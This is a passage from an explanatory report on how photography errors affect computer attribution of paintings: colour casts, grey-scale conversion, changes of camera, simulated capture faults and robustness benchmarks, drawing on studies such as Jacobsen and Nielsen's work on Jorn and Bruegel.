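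A patch with an average colour of (0.50, 0.40, 0.30) has a logit of 2 − 4.0 + 2.4 = 0.40, which gives a score of 60%. A warm colour cast that multiplies the red, green and blue channels by 1.10, 1.00 and 0.85 changes the patch to (0.55, 0.40, 0.255). The logit falls to 2 − 4.4 + 2.04 = −0.36, and the score falls to 41%. With a threshold of 50%, the program accepts the painting in the first photograph and rejects it in the second.

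The change in the logit is the sum, over the channels, of weight × (gain − 1) × pixel value:

Δz = (−8 × 0.10 × 0.50) + (8 × −0.15 × 0.30) = −0.40 − 0.36 = −0.76

Each term is multiplied by the pixel value, so the same cast affects pale areas more than dark ones. The score of a pale grey patch at (0.80, 0.80, 0.80) would fall by 1.60, and that of a dark one at (0.10, 0.10, 0.10) by only 0.20. Each term is also multiplied by the channel's weight, so an error in the green channel alone would leave this score unchanged, even if a person could easily see it. Delta E therefore can't predict how far a score will move. Two photographs with the same Delta E may affect a classifier very differently, depending on which colours the error changes and which the classifier has learned to use.

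Automatic white balance can push the score the other way. A simple version scales the colour channels until their averages match, on the assumption that the average of any scene is grey. It could change a painting's average from (0.50, 0.40, 0.30) to (0.40, 0.40, 0.40), giving a logit of 2.0 and a score of 88%. This correction removes the painting's warmth as if it came from the lamp, although it might come from the artist's palette or the varnish.

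A real network's response to a colour change depends on the rest of the image rather than on a fixed weight for red, so the arithmetic holds only approximately and only for small changes. Experiments are needed to measure how much real classifiers use colour.

### How much classifiers rely on colour

Researchers have long distrusted colour as evidence. *Toward Automated Discovery of Artistic Influence* (2014) states that colour and texture features vary greatly with digitisation and treats brushstrokes as a more meaningful description of a painting. Modern networks learn their own features, though, usually from colour images.

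The most direct measurement comes from *True Colours* (De Rooij, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University that has not been peer reviewed. De Rooij took a vision transformer trained on everyday photographs, kept it frozen, and trained a single layer on top of it to pick the artist of a WikiArt image from more than a hundred. Two further classifiers named the style, such as Realism, and the genre, meaning the type of subject. De Rooij trained all three on images in their ordinary colours.

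The thesis then tested the classifiers on altered copies of the images. One version was grey-scale. Another rotated every hue by the same angle around the colour wheel, between 20 and 340 degrees, which could turn blues into reds but kept the relations between colours the same. The third blended each image with a flat colour at 40% to 80% opacity. The table gives the share of images the classifiers identified correctly.

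| Alteration | Artist | Style | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated hues | 42.2% | 39.6% | 59.1% |
| Grey-scale | 40.0% | 35.5% | 58.4% |
| Colour overlay | 27.6% | 32.8% | 53.6% |

These figures cover the whole collection, including the 70% used for training, so the classifiers would probably do worse on unfamiliar paintings. In the rotation experiment, the artist classifier was right about 65% of the time at 20 degrees, a change that de Rooij judged almost invisible. Its accuracy then fell, and from about 100 degrees it stayed near 40%, roughly its grey-scale result, so badly wrong colours were about as damaging as no colour. Its accuracy was still far above chance, so it was also using composition, shapes or texture.

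The colour overlay reduced accuracy the most, but it also lowers contrast. Blending at 40% opacity shrinks every difference between neighbouring pixels to 60% of its original size, and blending at 80% shrinks it to 20%. The overlay is therefore closer to heavy haze plus a colour cast than to a cast alone. Accuracy barely changed between the weakest and strongest overlays, so the weakest already caused most of the loss.

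Altered colours also produced false attributions. With colour overlays, the artist classifier named Nicholas Roerich far too often, possibly because a flat tint makes other pictures resemble some of his. A colour cast could therefore raise a disputed painting's score as well as lower it. The classifier still recognised Edouard Cortès, possibly by reading his signature, according to the thesis.

The design limits what the results show about authentication. The network received each whole painting shrunk to 224 pixels square, so it had to rely mostly on colour and composition. A classifier that uses small patches at full size may depend less on colour. The test also ran grey images through a classifier trained mostly on coloured ones, so it measures how much that classifier depends on colour, not how much information grey images contain. Training a second classifier on grey copies would measure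 that.

Features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, changed less. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compares CLIP's description of each image with its description of a grey-scale copy. The average similarity was 0.90 for AI-generated pictures and 0.89 for the comparison set, where 1 means that the two descriptions point the same way. Removing colour blurred the boundary between the two groups only slightly. This result may not carry over to telling two painters apart, because painters who share subjects and handling may differ mainly in palette.

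Some programs deliberately use colour. The Van Gogh Museum's *Van Gogh's Sunflowers* says van Gogh learned from books on colour theory that complementary colours, such as red and green or blue and orange, reinforce each other. Berezhnoy, Postma and van den Herik measured how strongly his paintings use them in *Computer analysis of Van Gogh's complementary colours* (2007). Content Analysis of Paintings' *Computer analysis of Van Gogh's complementary colours* (2008) quotes the main steps from a conference version. The program separates an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It then runs Gabor filters over the colour channels in four directions and at four sizes, from 8 to 64 pixels square, to find places where one colour changes to its opposite.

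The team used 145 colour-calibrated paintings and confirmed art historians' account that van Gogh turned to complementary contrasts in his French period. Calibration matters because a colour error can hide such a contrast. For example, a stroke with red 0.42 and green 0.40 leans towards red by 0.02, and a neighbouring stroke with red 0.38 and green 0.40 leans towards green by 0.02. If the camera makes red 10% too strong, both strokes lean towards red, by 0.062 and 0.018, and the complementary contrast disappears. Calibration can't undo fading, however. Where red lake has faded, the measured contrast may be weaker than the one van Gogh painted.

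The way a program encodes colour determines which errors affect it. To separate van Gogh's Paris paintings from those he made in Arles, Jafarpour and colleagues described each pixel by its lightness Z and by two numbers, X and Y, whose direction gives the hue and whose length grows with saturation. They applied the wavelet transform to all three and combined the results:

w = √(|w_X|² + |w_Y|² + |w_Z|²)

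Rotating every hue by the same angle changes w_X and w_Y but not the sum of their squares, so w stays the same. Their features would therefore be unaffected by the kind of rotation in the Leiden thesis. Raising saturation by 20%, as film might, multiplies w_X and w_Y by 1.2 and so increases w. This is a problem for this task because specialists consider van Gogh's Arles colours more saturated than his Paris ones. The best program classified 73.7% of patches correctly, with patches from the same paintings in both the training and test groups. The team did not test how much the film affected this result.

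### Missing tests on cleaned paintings

No one appears to have published a test of an attribution classifier on photographs of one painting before and after cleaning, or on an image whose faded colours were restored digitally. De Rooij gives fading, yellowed varnish and restoration as reasons for studying colour, but tested only artificial changes and warns that these may not match real ones. A uniform hue rotation shifts every red in a painting, while fading weakens the colour only in strokes that contain a particular pigment.

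Photographs taken before and after conservation would make a useful test only if the lighting, camera and processing stayed the same. Otherwise, a change in score could come from differences between the photographs and not from removing the varnish. Cleaning also alters gloss and the contrast of dark passages, so isolating the effect of colour would require a second test on digitally restored colours.

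### What grey-scale input removes

Many brushwork programs avoid the problem by discarding colour, as Liu and colleagues did with their van Gogh scans. The usual conversion, which the Leiden thesis also used, is a weighted average:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Many different colours give the same Y, so an error that changes hue but not Y disappears in greyscale. In the invented example, the warm cast that reversed the colour classifier's result changes the patch's grey value by only about 2%, from 0.419 to 0.428.

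Contrast errors remain in full after a photograph is converted to greyscale, because they affect all three colour channels in the same way. If a tone adjustment replaces every channel value x with ax + b, the grey value Y becomes aY + b, since the three channel weights add up to 1. With a = 1.2, two strokes with grey values of 0.40 and 0.50 end up 0.12 apart instead of 0.10, and a brushwork filter responds 20% more strongly.

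Converting a photograph to grey-scale does not remove all colour error, because a colour cast can change the contrast between strokes. For example, adjacent orange (0.80, 0.45, 0.10) and blue (0.20, 0.45, 0.85) strokes have grey values of 0.515 and 0.421, a difference of 0.094. The same warm cast changes these values to 0.537 and 0.412, increasing the difference by a third to 0.125. A grey-scale classifier would therefore find stronger edges between van Gogh's orange and blue strokes in the warmer photograph, even though its input contains no hues.

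Converting images to grey-scale gives little protection against ageing either, because ageing also changes grey values. Darkened chrome yellow has a lower grey value than fresh paint, and a faded red lake usually has a higher one. A network that receives a grey version alongside the colour image, as in the Veronese study, can also still be affected by colour errors, because its input includes the original colours.

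## Does a verdict survive a second camera and simulated capture errors?

Photographing the same painting twice is a simple way to test whether the photograph can change a verdict. C. Robert Jacobsen, then a doctoral student at Aalborg University, and his supervisor, Morten Nielsen, used two very different cameras to photograph the same paintings by the Danish artist Asger Jorn (1914–1973) and his collaborators. They also altered images of drawings to imitate tilted cameras, poor lenses and heavy-handed editing. *Digital Painting Analysis* (Jacobsen, 2012) reports both experiments and an attempt to judge drawings that another museum had photographed.

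In *Authentication of paintings using hidden Markov modelling of contourlet coefficients*, Jacobsen and Nielsen (2011) explain that they left out their first dataset because camera distance, lighting and camera angle varied so much between images. The dataset consisted of scanned photographic negatives from the Portinari Project, which documents the work of the Brazilian painter Candido Portinari.

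### From fine detail to a distance between pictures

The method converts each image to grey, cuts it into patches of 1024 by 1024 pixels and applies a contourlet transform to each patch. The transform subtracts a blurred copy of the patch from the original, which leaves the fine detail, and sorts that detail by direction. It then repeats the process on a half-size version of the blurred copy to find coarser detail. An ordinary wavelet transform sorts detail into three directions, while Jacobsen used 8 at the two coarser levels and 16 at the two finer ones. A curator at Museum Jorn in Silkeborg told Jacobsen that Jorn's paintings contain almost no vertical or horizontal lines, so the extra directions suit them.

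A hidden Markov tree then summarises the detail, as in the Princeton group's work on Caspers's still lifes. The transform has eight main directions, each with six groups of coefficients. The tree has two standard deviations for each group, one for small coefficients and one for large, and two probabilities for each of the five links between groups. With one more probability for the starting state, the total is 2 × 6 + 2 × 5 + 1 = 23 numbers per direction, or 184 per patch.

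Most of the 184 numbers say little about authorship, so the method selects among them with a logistic regression:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁θ₁ + … + β₁₈₄θ₁₈₄

Here p is the probability that the patch is authentic, the θs are the 184 numbers, and the βs are weights that the program learns. A penalty on the total size of the weights pushes most of them to exactly zero. For the Jorn images, the best versions kept between 10 and 30. The distance between two patches is then

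d = |β₁| · |θ₁ − θ₁′| + … + |β₁₈₄| · |θ₁₈₄ − θ₁₈₄′|

so a number that helped to separate the two classes in training counts for more.

To compare two pictures, the program matches each patch of the first with the most similar patch in the second and measures the distance between them. It records the largest of these distances, repeats the process in the other direction, and keeps the larger of the two results. One unusual patch can therefore determine the distance between two pictures, and glare could produce such a patch as easily as another painter's work could. A system that averages patch scores would dilute the effect.

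For the Jorn paintings, the program placed the pictures on a flat map whose distances matched the calculated ones as closely as possible, then drew a straight line between the two classes. Jacobsen and Nielsen later published the method in *Signal Processing* as *Stylometry of paintings using hidden Markov modelling of contourlet transforms* (2013).

### Jorn's paintings through two cameras

Jacobsen and Nielsen photographed 15 paintings where they hung in Museum Jorn. Twelve were by Jorn. The other three were one by Jacqueline de Jong, one by Helmut Sturm, and one by Jorn and Enrico Baj together, so the contrast set included some of Jorn's own work. They used two cameras, a Canon PowerShot G2, which saved JPEG files, and a Nikon D90, whose raw files they exported as lossless TIFFs.

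The Canon stayed at the same distance from every painting. The Nikon's distance varied, but the camera recorded its focus distance, so the scale could be corrected. With a fixed lens, a photograph taken from one metre has twice as many pixels per centimetre of paint as one taken from two metres, so it has to be shrunk to half its width to match. Some paintings needed several photographs, and the 15 paintings gave 44 images.

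The first test used only one camera. The program classified each image after training on the others, then did the same for whole paintings, combining all the photographs of each painting.

| | By Jorn | Not by Jorn | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 28 of 31 | 11 of 13 | 39 of 44 |
| Whole paintings | 9 of 12 | 2 of 3 | 11 of 15 |

The image figures look better than the painting figures partly because the training set could still include photographs of other parts of the painting being tested. The painting figures avoid this problem, but a program that always answered "Jorn" would have classified 12 of the 15 correctly, one more than this method did. Jacobsen also chose the penalty strength and image size that gave the best results in the same kind of test, which probably inflated both sets of figures.

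In the second test, the program trained on the Nikon images and correctly classified 30 of 36 Canon images of the same paintings. The Nikon files had far more pixels per centimetre, so Jacobsen compared the size of the same painted element in both photographs and shrank the Nikon images by hand until the sizes agreed. He calls the comparison meaningless without this step. Even within one camera's images, an unsuitable image size could stop the regression from reaching a solution.

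Because the paintings were the same, the test isolates the effect of the camera better than a comparison between two collections would. A painting could have changed sides of the line only because of the photographs or the random starting values used to fit the hidden Markov trees. Reusing the paintings also makes the test easy, since the training set already contained all of them. A Canon image only had to fall on the same side of the line as the Nikon images of the same canvas. The result therefore does not show how well the program would attribute an unfamiliar painting photographed with a new camera.

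The six errors do not measure the camera effect either. The program had misjudged Sturm's painting at every penalty setting with one camera, so some of the six may be unrelated to the change of camera. A better measure would be the number of paintings whose verdict differed between the cameras, which Jacobsen does not report. The program's accuracy should also be compared with that of always answering "Jorn", which would have given about 25 correct out of 36 if the Canon set had the same share of Jorns as the 44 images.

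The two cameras differed in resolution, lens, tone processing and file format, so we can't tell from the test which of these affected the results. Jacobsen left JPEG compression for later work. The lighting did not vary like this, because the paintings hung in even museum light. This matters for Jorn because he used very thick paint, and side light from a window would have shaded its ridges in a way that neither camera recorded.

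Small changes in the analysis moved the score about as much as a change of camera might. In their earlier report, Jacobsen and Nielsen gave 32 correct out of 36, instead of 30, for the same cross-camera test. They also reported 6 to 11 errors among the 44 images, depending on how many directions the transform used.

### Pairs by the same hand

The method failed on the seven pairs of still lifes that Caspers painted for the Princeton group, all scanned on one machine. On the map, each copy fell beside its original and away from the other pairs, so the program grouped the scans by picture instead of by whether they were copies. The regression did not reach a solution for many settings.

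Jacobsen offers two explanations. The two versions may really be alike in style, since Caspers painted both, and the program may have picked up each pair's own combination of canvas, paint and brushes. In a separate experiment with a different method, many of the patterns that a program learned from her paintings on coarse linen resembled the weave. The versions in each pair also share a composition, so the map can't show whether composition or materials placed them close together.

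He also placed Caspers's paintings on a map built from the Jorn images. They did not overlap with either class, as he expected for unrelated work. However, her paintings were digitised on a flatbed scanner and the Jorns were photographed with cameras, so part of the gap could come from the equipment.

### Thirteen drawings with simulated errors

*Robustness of digital artist authentication* (Jacobsen and Nielsen, 2011) uses 13 drawings catalogued by the Metropolitan Museum of Art, eight by Pieter Bruegel the Elder and five imitations. Jacobsen and Nielsen chose this set because the method separated the two classes clearly. The set therefore favours a finding of robustness, because an error has to shift a drawing a long way towards the other class to change its verdict. A smaller shift would change the verdict on a disputed work near the boundary.

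They also replaced the dividing line with a simpler rule, which gives a drawing the class of its nearest training drawing, or the majority class of its nearest three.

With unaltered files, the version in the thesis classified 12 of the 13 drawings correctly, each time leaving out the drawing under test. It missed only *Solicitudo Rustica*, an imitation that lies far from both groups. The 2011 version got 11 of the same drawings right, and always answering "Bruegel" would have got 8. Even if the 13 were a random sample of such drawings, the usual 95% interval for the thesis version's true accuracy would run from about 64% to nearly 100%.

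Fitting a hidden Markov tree starts from random values, so two runs on the same file give slightly different numbers. Jacobsen and Nielsen fitted the models to the originals 30 times to see how much this mattered. The numbers varied more for some drawings than for others, but the verdicts were always right when the classifier used only the nearest neighbour. They then simulated six capture errors.

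| Error | How they imitated it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated camera | Turned the image | −4° to 4°, in steps of 1° |
| Camera not parallel to the drawing (keystone effect) | Moved the corners of the image | Ten random shapes, with the largest shift equal to 2.5% of a side |
| Lens distortion | Moved each point from distance r to r + a·r² from the centre | a = 0, ±0.00001 and ±0.0001 |
| Exposure | Changed the setting in a photo editor | −0.5 to +0.75, in steps of 0.25 |
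| Sharpening | Applied a standard filter | Off, or the software's default |
| Contrast | Turned the most extreme pixels fully black or white and stretched the rest | 0, 2, 4 and 6% of pixels |

If the distances r are in pixels, the strongest lens distortion would shift a point that lies 1,000 pixels from the centre by 100 pixels. If the editor's exposure settings are photographic stops, they range from about 29% less light to 68% more.

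The first two errors, rotation and keystone distortion, come from the camera's position, and the researchers tested all 90 combinations of them. Averaged over the keystone shapes, accuracy at every rotation was between 96% and 99% with one neighbour and between 89% and 92% with three. The three-neighbour figures are close to the result without simulated errors, which was 12 out of 13.

The program compared the altered files with the unaltered originals, so a drawing turned by four degrees could have its own unturned image as its nearest neighbour. This explains how accuracy with one neighbour could exceed the 92% that the program reached when it had to classify each drawing from the others. The test shows only that a small tilt rarely moved a drawing closer to one of the wrong class than to its own original. Most altered images differed from their originals by more than the random variation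 between runs, but in this set, where the classes were well separated, that seldom changed the verdict.

The other four errors, which concern how the camera records the image, gave 240 combinations and much worse results. The program classified between 5 and 12 drawings correctly with one neighbour, and between 8 and 12 with three. Roughly a quarter of the combinations scored above 8 with three neighbours, and none of these had increased contrast. Since only 60 of the 240 combinations left the contrast unchanged, nearly all of those 60 must have scored 9 or more. Increased contrast therefore caused most of the loss in accuracy, while lens distortion, exposure and sharpening did fairly little harm by themselves within the tested ranges.

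The researchers found that the contrast change disrupted the finest details and brought out the background until it could look like pen strokes. If clipping keeps only the tones from 0.35 to 0.85, where 0 is black and 1 is white, stretching them over the whole scale doubles the remaining differences between neighbouring pixels, including those from the grain of the paper.

One of the method's safeguards also fails against this kind of change. Jacobsen proves that the distance between two pictures does not depend on the range of pixel values. If every image has k times the contrast, the standard deviations grow by a factor of k and the learned weights shrink by the same factor, so the two cancel. This works only when all the images change together. Suppose one of the selected numbers is a standard deviation that is 10 for a drawing and 12 for an imitation. If a new photograph of the genuine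 drawing has 20% more contrast than the training photograph, its value rises to 12 and matches the imitation.

### A contrast error in one set of images or in both

Jacobsen and Nielsen then tried a gentler contrast change, which replaces each tone x with x^γ and clips no tones. A γ below 1 lightens the image and shrinks the differences among pale tones. For example, γ = 0.5 moves ink at 0.5 and paper at 0.9 to 0.71 and 0.95, which reduces the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.24.

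They scored these images in two ways. One compared each altered drawing with the unaltered originals. The other altered all 13 drawings equally and classified each from the other 12. The table shows how many of the 13 drawings were classified correctly with one neighbour in each version of the study.

| γ | Altered drawings against originals, thesis | All drawings altered equally, thesis | Altered drawings against originals, 2011 | All drawings altered equally, 2011 |
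|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 1.0 (unaltered) | 13 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 7 |

The thesis columns are a clear example of distribution shift. At γ = 0.1 the drawings look badly washed out, yet the program still separated Bruegels from imitations 12 times out of 13 when all the files had the same fault. When only the drawings under test had it, the program was right 5 times out of 13. The washed-out images still contained information about authorship, but training on unaltered images did not teach the program to recognise it.

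The set contains five imitations, so a program that called every drawing an imitation would also score 5. In the clipping experiment, the lowest score with three neighbours was 8, the same as a program would get by calling every drawing a Bruegel. The study does not give results for individual drawings, but these scores suggest that a strong contrast error can push a whole set of photographs towards one answer, and that different errors can push towards different answers.

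A nearest-neighbour rule gives an answer even when the nearest neighbour is very far away, so Jacobsen and Nielsen warn against relying on the automatic verdict alone. In their earlier report, they tried the Jorn classifier on a photograph of peppers. The regression gave an 82% probability that it was not by Jorn, as if it were a plausible candidate, but it stood out as an outlier on the map. A program that reported the distance to the nearest neighbour could warn its user that a photograph was unlike anything in training.

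The researchers conclude that a contrast change without clipping improves their method, but the evidence is thin. In the thesis, with three neighbours, the score rose by only one drawing, from 12 for the unaltered files to 13 at γ = 0.9. The same table also differs between the 2011 study and the thesis, which use two versions of the method. At γ = 1.2, with all the drawings altered equally, the study reports 7 correct answers and the thesis 12 on the same drawings. This difference of five is larger than most of the effects that either version was meant to measure.

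The simulations also omitted blur, because Jacobsen and Nielsen assumed that a photographer would use a tripod. A tripod does not prevent blur from poor focus or a soft lens, and differences in sharpness had misled the Princeton group's measure of hesitant brushwork. The simulations also left out noise, glare and changes in the direction of the light, and all the files were in a lossless format. The study's conclusion that the algorithms are "suitable for real world data" therefore rests on tests of a few geometric and tonal errors in one set of drawings.

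### Drawings from Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011, Jacobsen obtained images from the National Gallery of Denmark, which had recently shown that a painting it once attributed to Bruegel dated from after his death. He tried to compare an infrared photograph of the drawing beneath the paint with the 13 drawings, but got no reasonable results. The museum also had seven drawings related to Bruegel: one by Pieter Bruegel, two by his son Jan, and four by unknown artists.

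The training files were older and had lower resolution, and a first attempt at classifying the Danish files failed. Jacobsen couldn't match the scale of the two sets using the distance to the drawing, which the old files did not record, or by comparing a shared motif, because the sets showed different drawings. He matched the width of the pen strokes instead. Software found the edges of strokes in each image, and he selected some non-overlapping strokes by hand. A program then filled in each selected stroke and estimated its width. Strokes in the Danish images were about twice as wide in pixels, so he halved the size of those images.

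This procedure assumes that all the artists used lines of about the same width. If an imitator had drawn with a broader pen, the rescaling would have removed a real difference between the two artists. Measuring the sheets of paper would have given the number of pixels per centimetre without any assumption about the artist.

After rescaling, Jacobsen found the three nearest training drawings for each of the seven. The table lists them from nearest to farthest, with the resulting verdicts.

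| Drawing | Attribution | Three nearest training drawings | Verdict from one | Verdict from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KKSgb7860 | Pieter Bruegel | Bruegel, Bruegel, Bruegel | Bruegel | Bruegel |
| KKS7294 | Jan Bruegel | Imitation, Bruegel, Bruegel | Imitation | Bruegel |
| KKS7265 | Jan Bruegel | Imitation, Bruegel, Bruegel | Imitation | Bruegel |
| KKSgb9869 | Unknown | Bruegel, Bruegel, Bruegel | Bruegel | Bruegel |
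| KKSgb6569 | Unknown | Bruegel, Imitation, Bruegel | Bruegel | Bruegel |
| KKS6568 | Unknown | Bruegel, Imitation, Bruegel | Bruegel | Bruegel |
| KKSgb9871 | Unknown | Imitation, Imitation, Imitation | Imitation | Imitation |

Jacobsen considers the arrangement satisfactory because the drawing by Pieter lies closest to the genuine training drawings, those by Jan lie further away, and the unknown ones fall in between. With one neighbour, the program correctly attributes all three drawings whose artist is known. With three neighbours, it attributes both of Jan's drawings to his father. The experiment does not show which rule is better.

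The two correct answers for Jan also depend on a single training drawing, *Solicitudo Rustica*, the imitation that the program had misclassified in the original set. It is the nearest neighbour in both cases. Without it, and with the other distances unchanged, the nearest neighbour of each would have been a genuine Bruegel. Jacobsen also tried several contrast settings on the Danish images and kept the unaltered files because they gave the best results, so he chose his procedure partly by how well it worked on the same seven drawings he was testing.

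He ran a second method on the same files as a check. It learns small building blocks from the genuine drawings, then measures how few of them are needed to reproduce patches of a new drawing. By this measure, all seven drawings, including both by Jan, were closer to the genuine works than the known imitations were, and the result was highly statistically significant. But that significance comes from repeatedly sampling random patches from the same files, which can't average out an effect of the museum's camera.

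Jacobsen's thesis ends more cautiously than the robustness study. He writes that sets of images obtained in significantly different ways cannot be realistically compared, and that the field needs a standard for collecting them. He adds that researchers cannot define one until they better understand which factors influence an automatic verdict.

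## How do deep networks cope with visitor photographs, printed reproductions and degraded files?

Jacobsen and Nielsen simulated capture errors on 13 drawings, using features they had designed by hand. Researchers now run the same kind of experiment, called a stress test, on neural networks with thousands of images, but most of those images show everyday objects. In the largest tests on art, a network has to recognise a known work in a visitor's snapshot rather than name the painter of an unfamiliar one.

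### How a stress test works

The tester trains a network, fixes its weights and measures its accuracy on held-out images. The tester then damages copies of those images by known amounts, for example with blur of σ = 1, 2 and 3 pixels, and measures accuracy again at each level. A plot of accuracy against severity shows whether accuracy falls gradually or drops sharply at some point. Every damaged image has an undamaged original with the same label, so the damage explains any change in the network's answer.

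The standard version comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of damage at five severities each. The result, ImageNet-C, covers noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Some faults are harder than others, so they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

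CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities of one fault, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The table gives this ratio for ResNet-50, a network type also used in attribution studies, on the faults most likely to affect a photograph of a painting. The first row is the same comparison on undamaged images.

| Damage | Likely cause when photographing a painting | ResNet-50's errors as a share of AlexNet's |
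|---|---|---|
| None | | 55% |
| Brightness | Wrong exposure | 57% |
| Contrast | Haze or heavy tone editing | 71% |
| Defocus blur | Poor focus | 75% |
| Pixelation | Enlarging a small file | 77% |
| JPEG | Repeated saving or a small web file | 77% |
| Motion blur | Hand-held camera | 78% |
| Gaussian noise | Weak light | 80% |

ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet 43.5%, but ResNet-50 lost much of that lead on blurred, noisy or compressed images. Accuracy measured on good photographs can therefore exaggerate how much better a newer network will do on poor ones.

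ImageNet-C omits several faults that matter for paintings, such as colour casts, glare from varnish and light from one side. Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, ImageNet-P, adds tilt, rotation and changes of scale. Each of its sequences has more than 30 frames, and the picture changes slightly from one frame to the next. The score is the flip probability, the share of neighbouring pairs of frames for which the network gives different answers. For noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the clean original instead.

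The flip rate, the share of paintings whose verdict changes from one photograph to another, can show changes that accuracy hides. Suppose a classifier judges 85 of 100 paintings correctly from studio photographs. With phone photographs, 8 of its correct verdicts become wrong and 7 of its wrong ones become right. Accuracy falls only from 85% to 84%, but 15 paintings receive a different verdict. A low flip rate does not show that a classifier is accurate, since a program that always answers "yes" has a flip rate of zero.

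The severity of a fault also depends on the stage at which the tester applies it. Dobbs, Nayeem and colleagues (2023), in *Contemporary Art Authentication with Large-Scale Classification*, resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and identified the artist of about 65% of test images from among 2,368 candidates. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide has a blur of σ = 2 pixels, shrinking it to 224 pixels reduces the blur to 0.11 pixels, and a pattern that repeats every four pixels in the small image keeps 98% of its contrast. A network that works on full-size patches of the same photograph would receive less than 1% of the contrast of a four-pixel pattern, so "tested with blur of 2 pixels" means little without the image size.

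Later work has questioned how well ImageNet-C represents real use. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) built a second benchmark meant to be closer to the faults that occur in practice. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who argue that ImageNet-C often underestimates robustness because it tests networks with no prior knowledge of the damage, whereas a deployed system may encounter the same fault many times and could adjust to it. This objection is weaker for attribution, because an owner usually sends photographs of one painting, taken with one camera, which gives a program little to adjust to.

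### Photographs taken by museum visitors

Artificial damage is easy to control, but a real snapshot combines several faults at once. Two public datasets pair controlled photographs of museum objects with uncontrolled ones.

The first grew out of a pilot that Zhang, Tas and Koniusz (2017) describe in *Artwork Identification from Wearable Camera Images for Enhancing Experience of Museum Audiences*. They photographed 79 paintings in the Shenzhen Museum of Arts with an ordinary phone, two to six times each. Six volunteers then walked through the rooms wearing cameras that took a picture every ten seconds, which produced 515 test images. The volunteers did not aim the cameras, so many pictures are tilted or cropped, and paintings that hang close together often appear in the same picture.

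Koniusz, Tas and colleagues (2018), in *Museum Exhibit Identification Challenge for Domain Adaptation and Beyond*, extended this to 866 objects in ten exhibition spaces with a dataset called Open MIC. Its training photographs are careful phone pictures, not studio photographs, with each object centred and unobstructed. A network trained only on them identified the main object in 34.2% of the pictures taken with wearable cameras. In a separate test on the Shenzhen paintings alone, with fewer candidates, the figure was 47.7%. Adding a few wearable-camera pictures of each object to the training, and training the network to describe the two kinds of picture similarly, raised these results to 64.2% and 64.3%.

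Koniusz and colleagues also labelled the faults in each picture. The table shows the accuracy of the better-trained network on all 866 objects.

| Fault in the wearable-camera picture | Objects identified |
|---|---|
| No visible fault | 81.0% |
| Shadow across the object | 70.4% |
| Reflections, for example in a glass case | 67.5% |
| Part of the object cut off | 65.3% |
| Spots of glare | 64.0% |
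| Tilted viewpoint | 58.6% |
| Part of the object hidden | 56.4% |
| Blur | 51.6% |
| Low light | 48.6% |
| Object small or far away | 34.1% |

Distance was the most harmful single fault, and combinations of faults were worse. Accuracy fell to 21.0% for small objects in blurred pictures. It was 70.6% when up to a fifth of the object was cut off and 59.0% when more was missing. These percentages do not isolate the effect of each fault, because most pictures had more than one and dim rooms may also hold objects that are hard to tell apart. The group without faults was very small, but the network trained only on phone pictures identified 65.5% of the pictures in it, nearly twice its overall rate, which suggests that capture conditions explain much of the loss.

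The second dataset is closer to the situation of an attribution company, because its training images come from a museum's own photographers. *The Met Dataset* (Ypsilantis, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) contains 397,121 studio photographs of 224,408 objects in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and more than 60% of the objects have only one photograph. The test set has 1,003 photographs by visitors and 18,316 distractors, which are images that show nothing in the training set. The best single network matched 55.0% of the visitor photographs to the right object. The study did not test the same network on a second studio photograph of each object, so the other 45% cannot all be blamed on the visitors' cameras.

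The distractors, which are pictures of things the museum does not own, test whether a network has low confidence when no correct answer exists. Ypsilantis and colleagues rank all the answers by the network's confidence and give a high score, out of 100, only if the correct answers come first. The best network scored 52.4 without distractors and 36.1 with them, because its confidence in its answers to distractors was often high. An attribution classifier has the same problem when the true painter is missing from its training set.

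The latest results on this dataset are in *SynGallery* (Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues, 2026). Its best network, trained partly on computer-generated views of the museum's paintings hanging in imaginary galleries, identified 574 of the 1,003 visitor photographs (57.2%). An easier test used 148 visitor photographs of paintings and a database of only those paintings. A network trained on studio photographs identified 104 of them, and one trained on the same number of generated views identified 111. When the generated views showed each painting only from the front, the number fell back to 104. Viewing angle therefore seems to account for much of the difference between studio and visitor photographs, although the evidence is a gain of seven pictures.

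Bartkowiak and colleagues also added blur, noise, lower resolution and JPEG compression to the generated views, since visitors' photographs have these faults. This lowered the network's ranking score by up to 3.8 points. They suggest that the damage destroyed brushwork and other small details that the network needed. Because they damaged only the training images, the experiment does not show how accuracy falls as a photograph deteriorates.

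### Recognising a picture and attributing one

A network that can identify a painting from a tilted snapshot may still be unable to attribute one, because the two tasks rely on different evidence. To identify a known work, the network converts the snapshot into a list of numbers and finds the closest match among the lists for the photographs in its database. The snapshot and the studio photograph of the work show the same composition. Blur or a colour cast can move the snapshot's list far from the studio photograph's, but the answer stays right as long as the lists for all other works are further away.

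A painting to be attributed has no matching image in the database and shares only a manner of painting with the artist's other works. That manner may lie in brushwork, colour or habits of drawing, and a skilled imitator shares much of it. The remaining differences can be so small that a change of lens hides them. Frank and Frank also describe attribution and forgery detection as harder than sorting art images by movement or style, and say that few researchers had attempted them by 2020.

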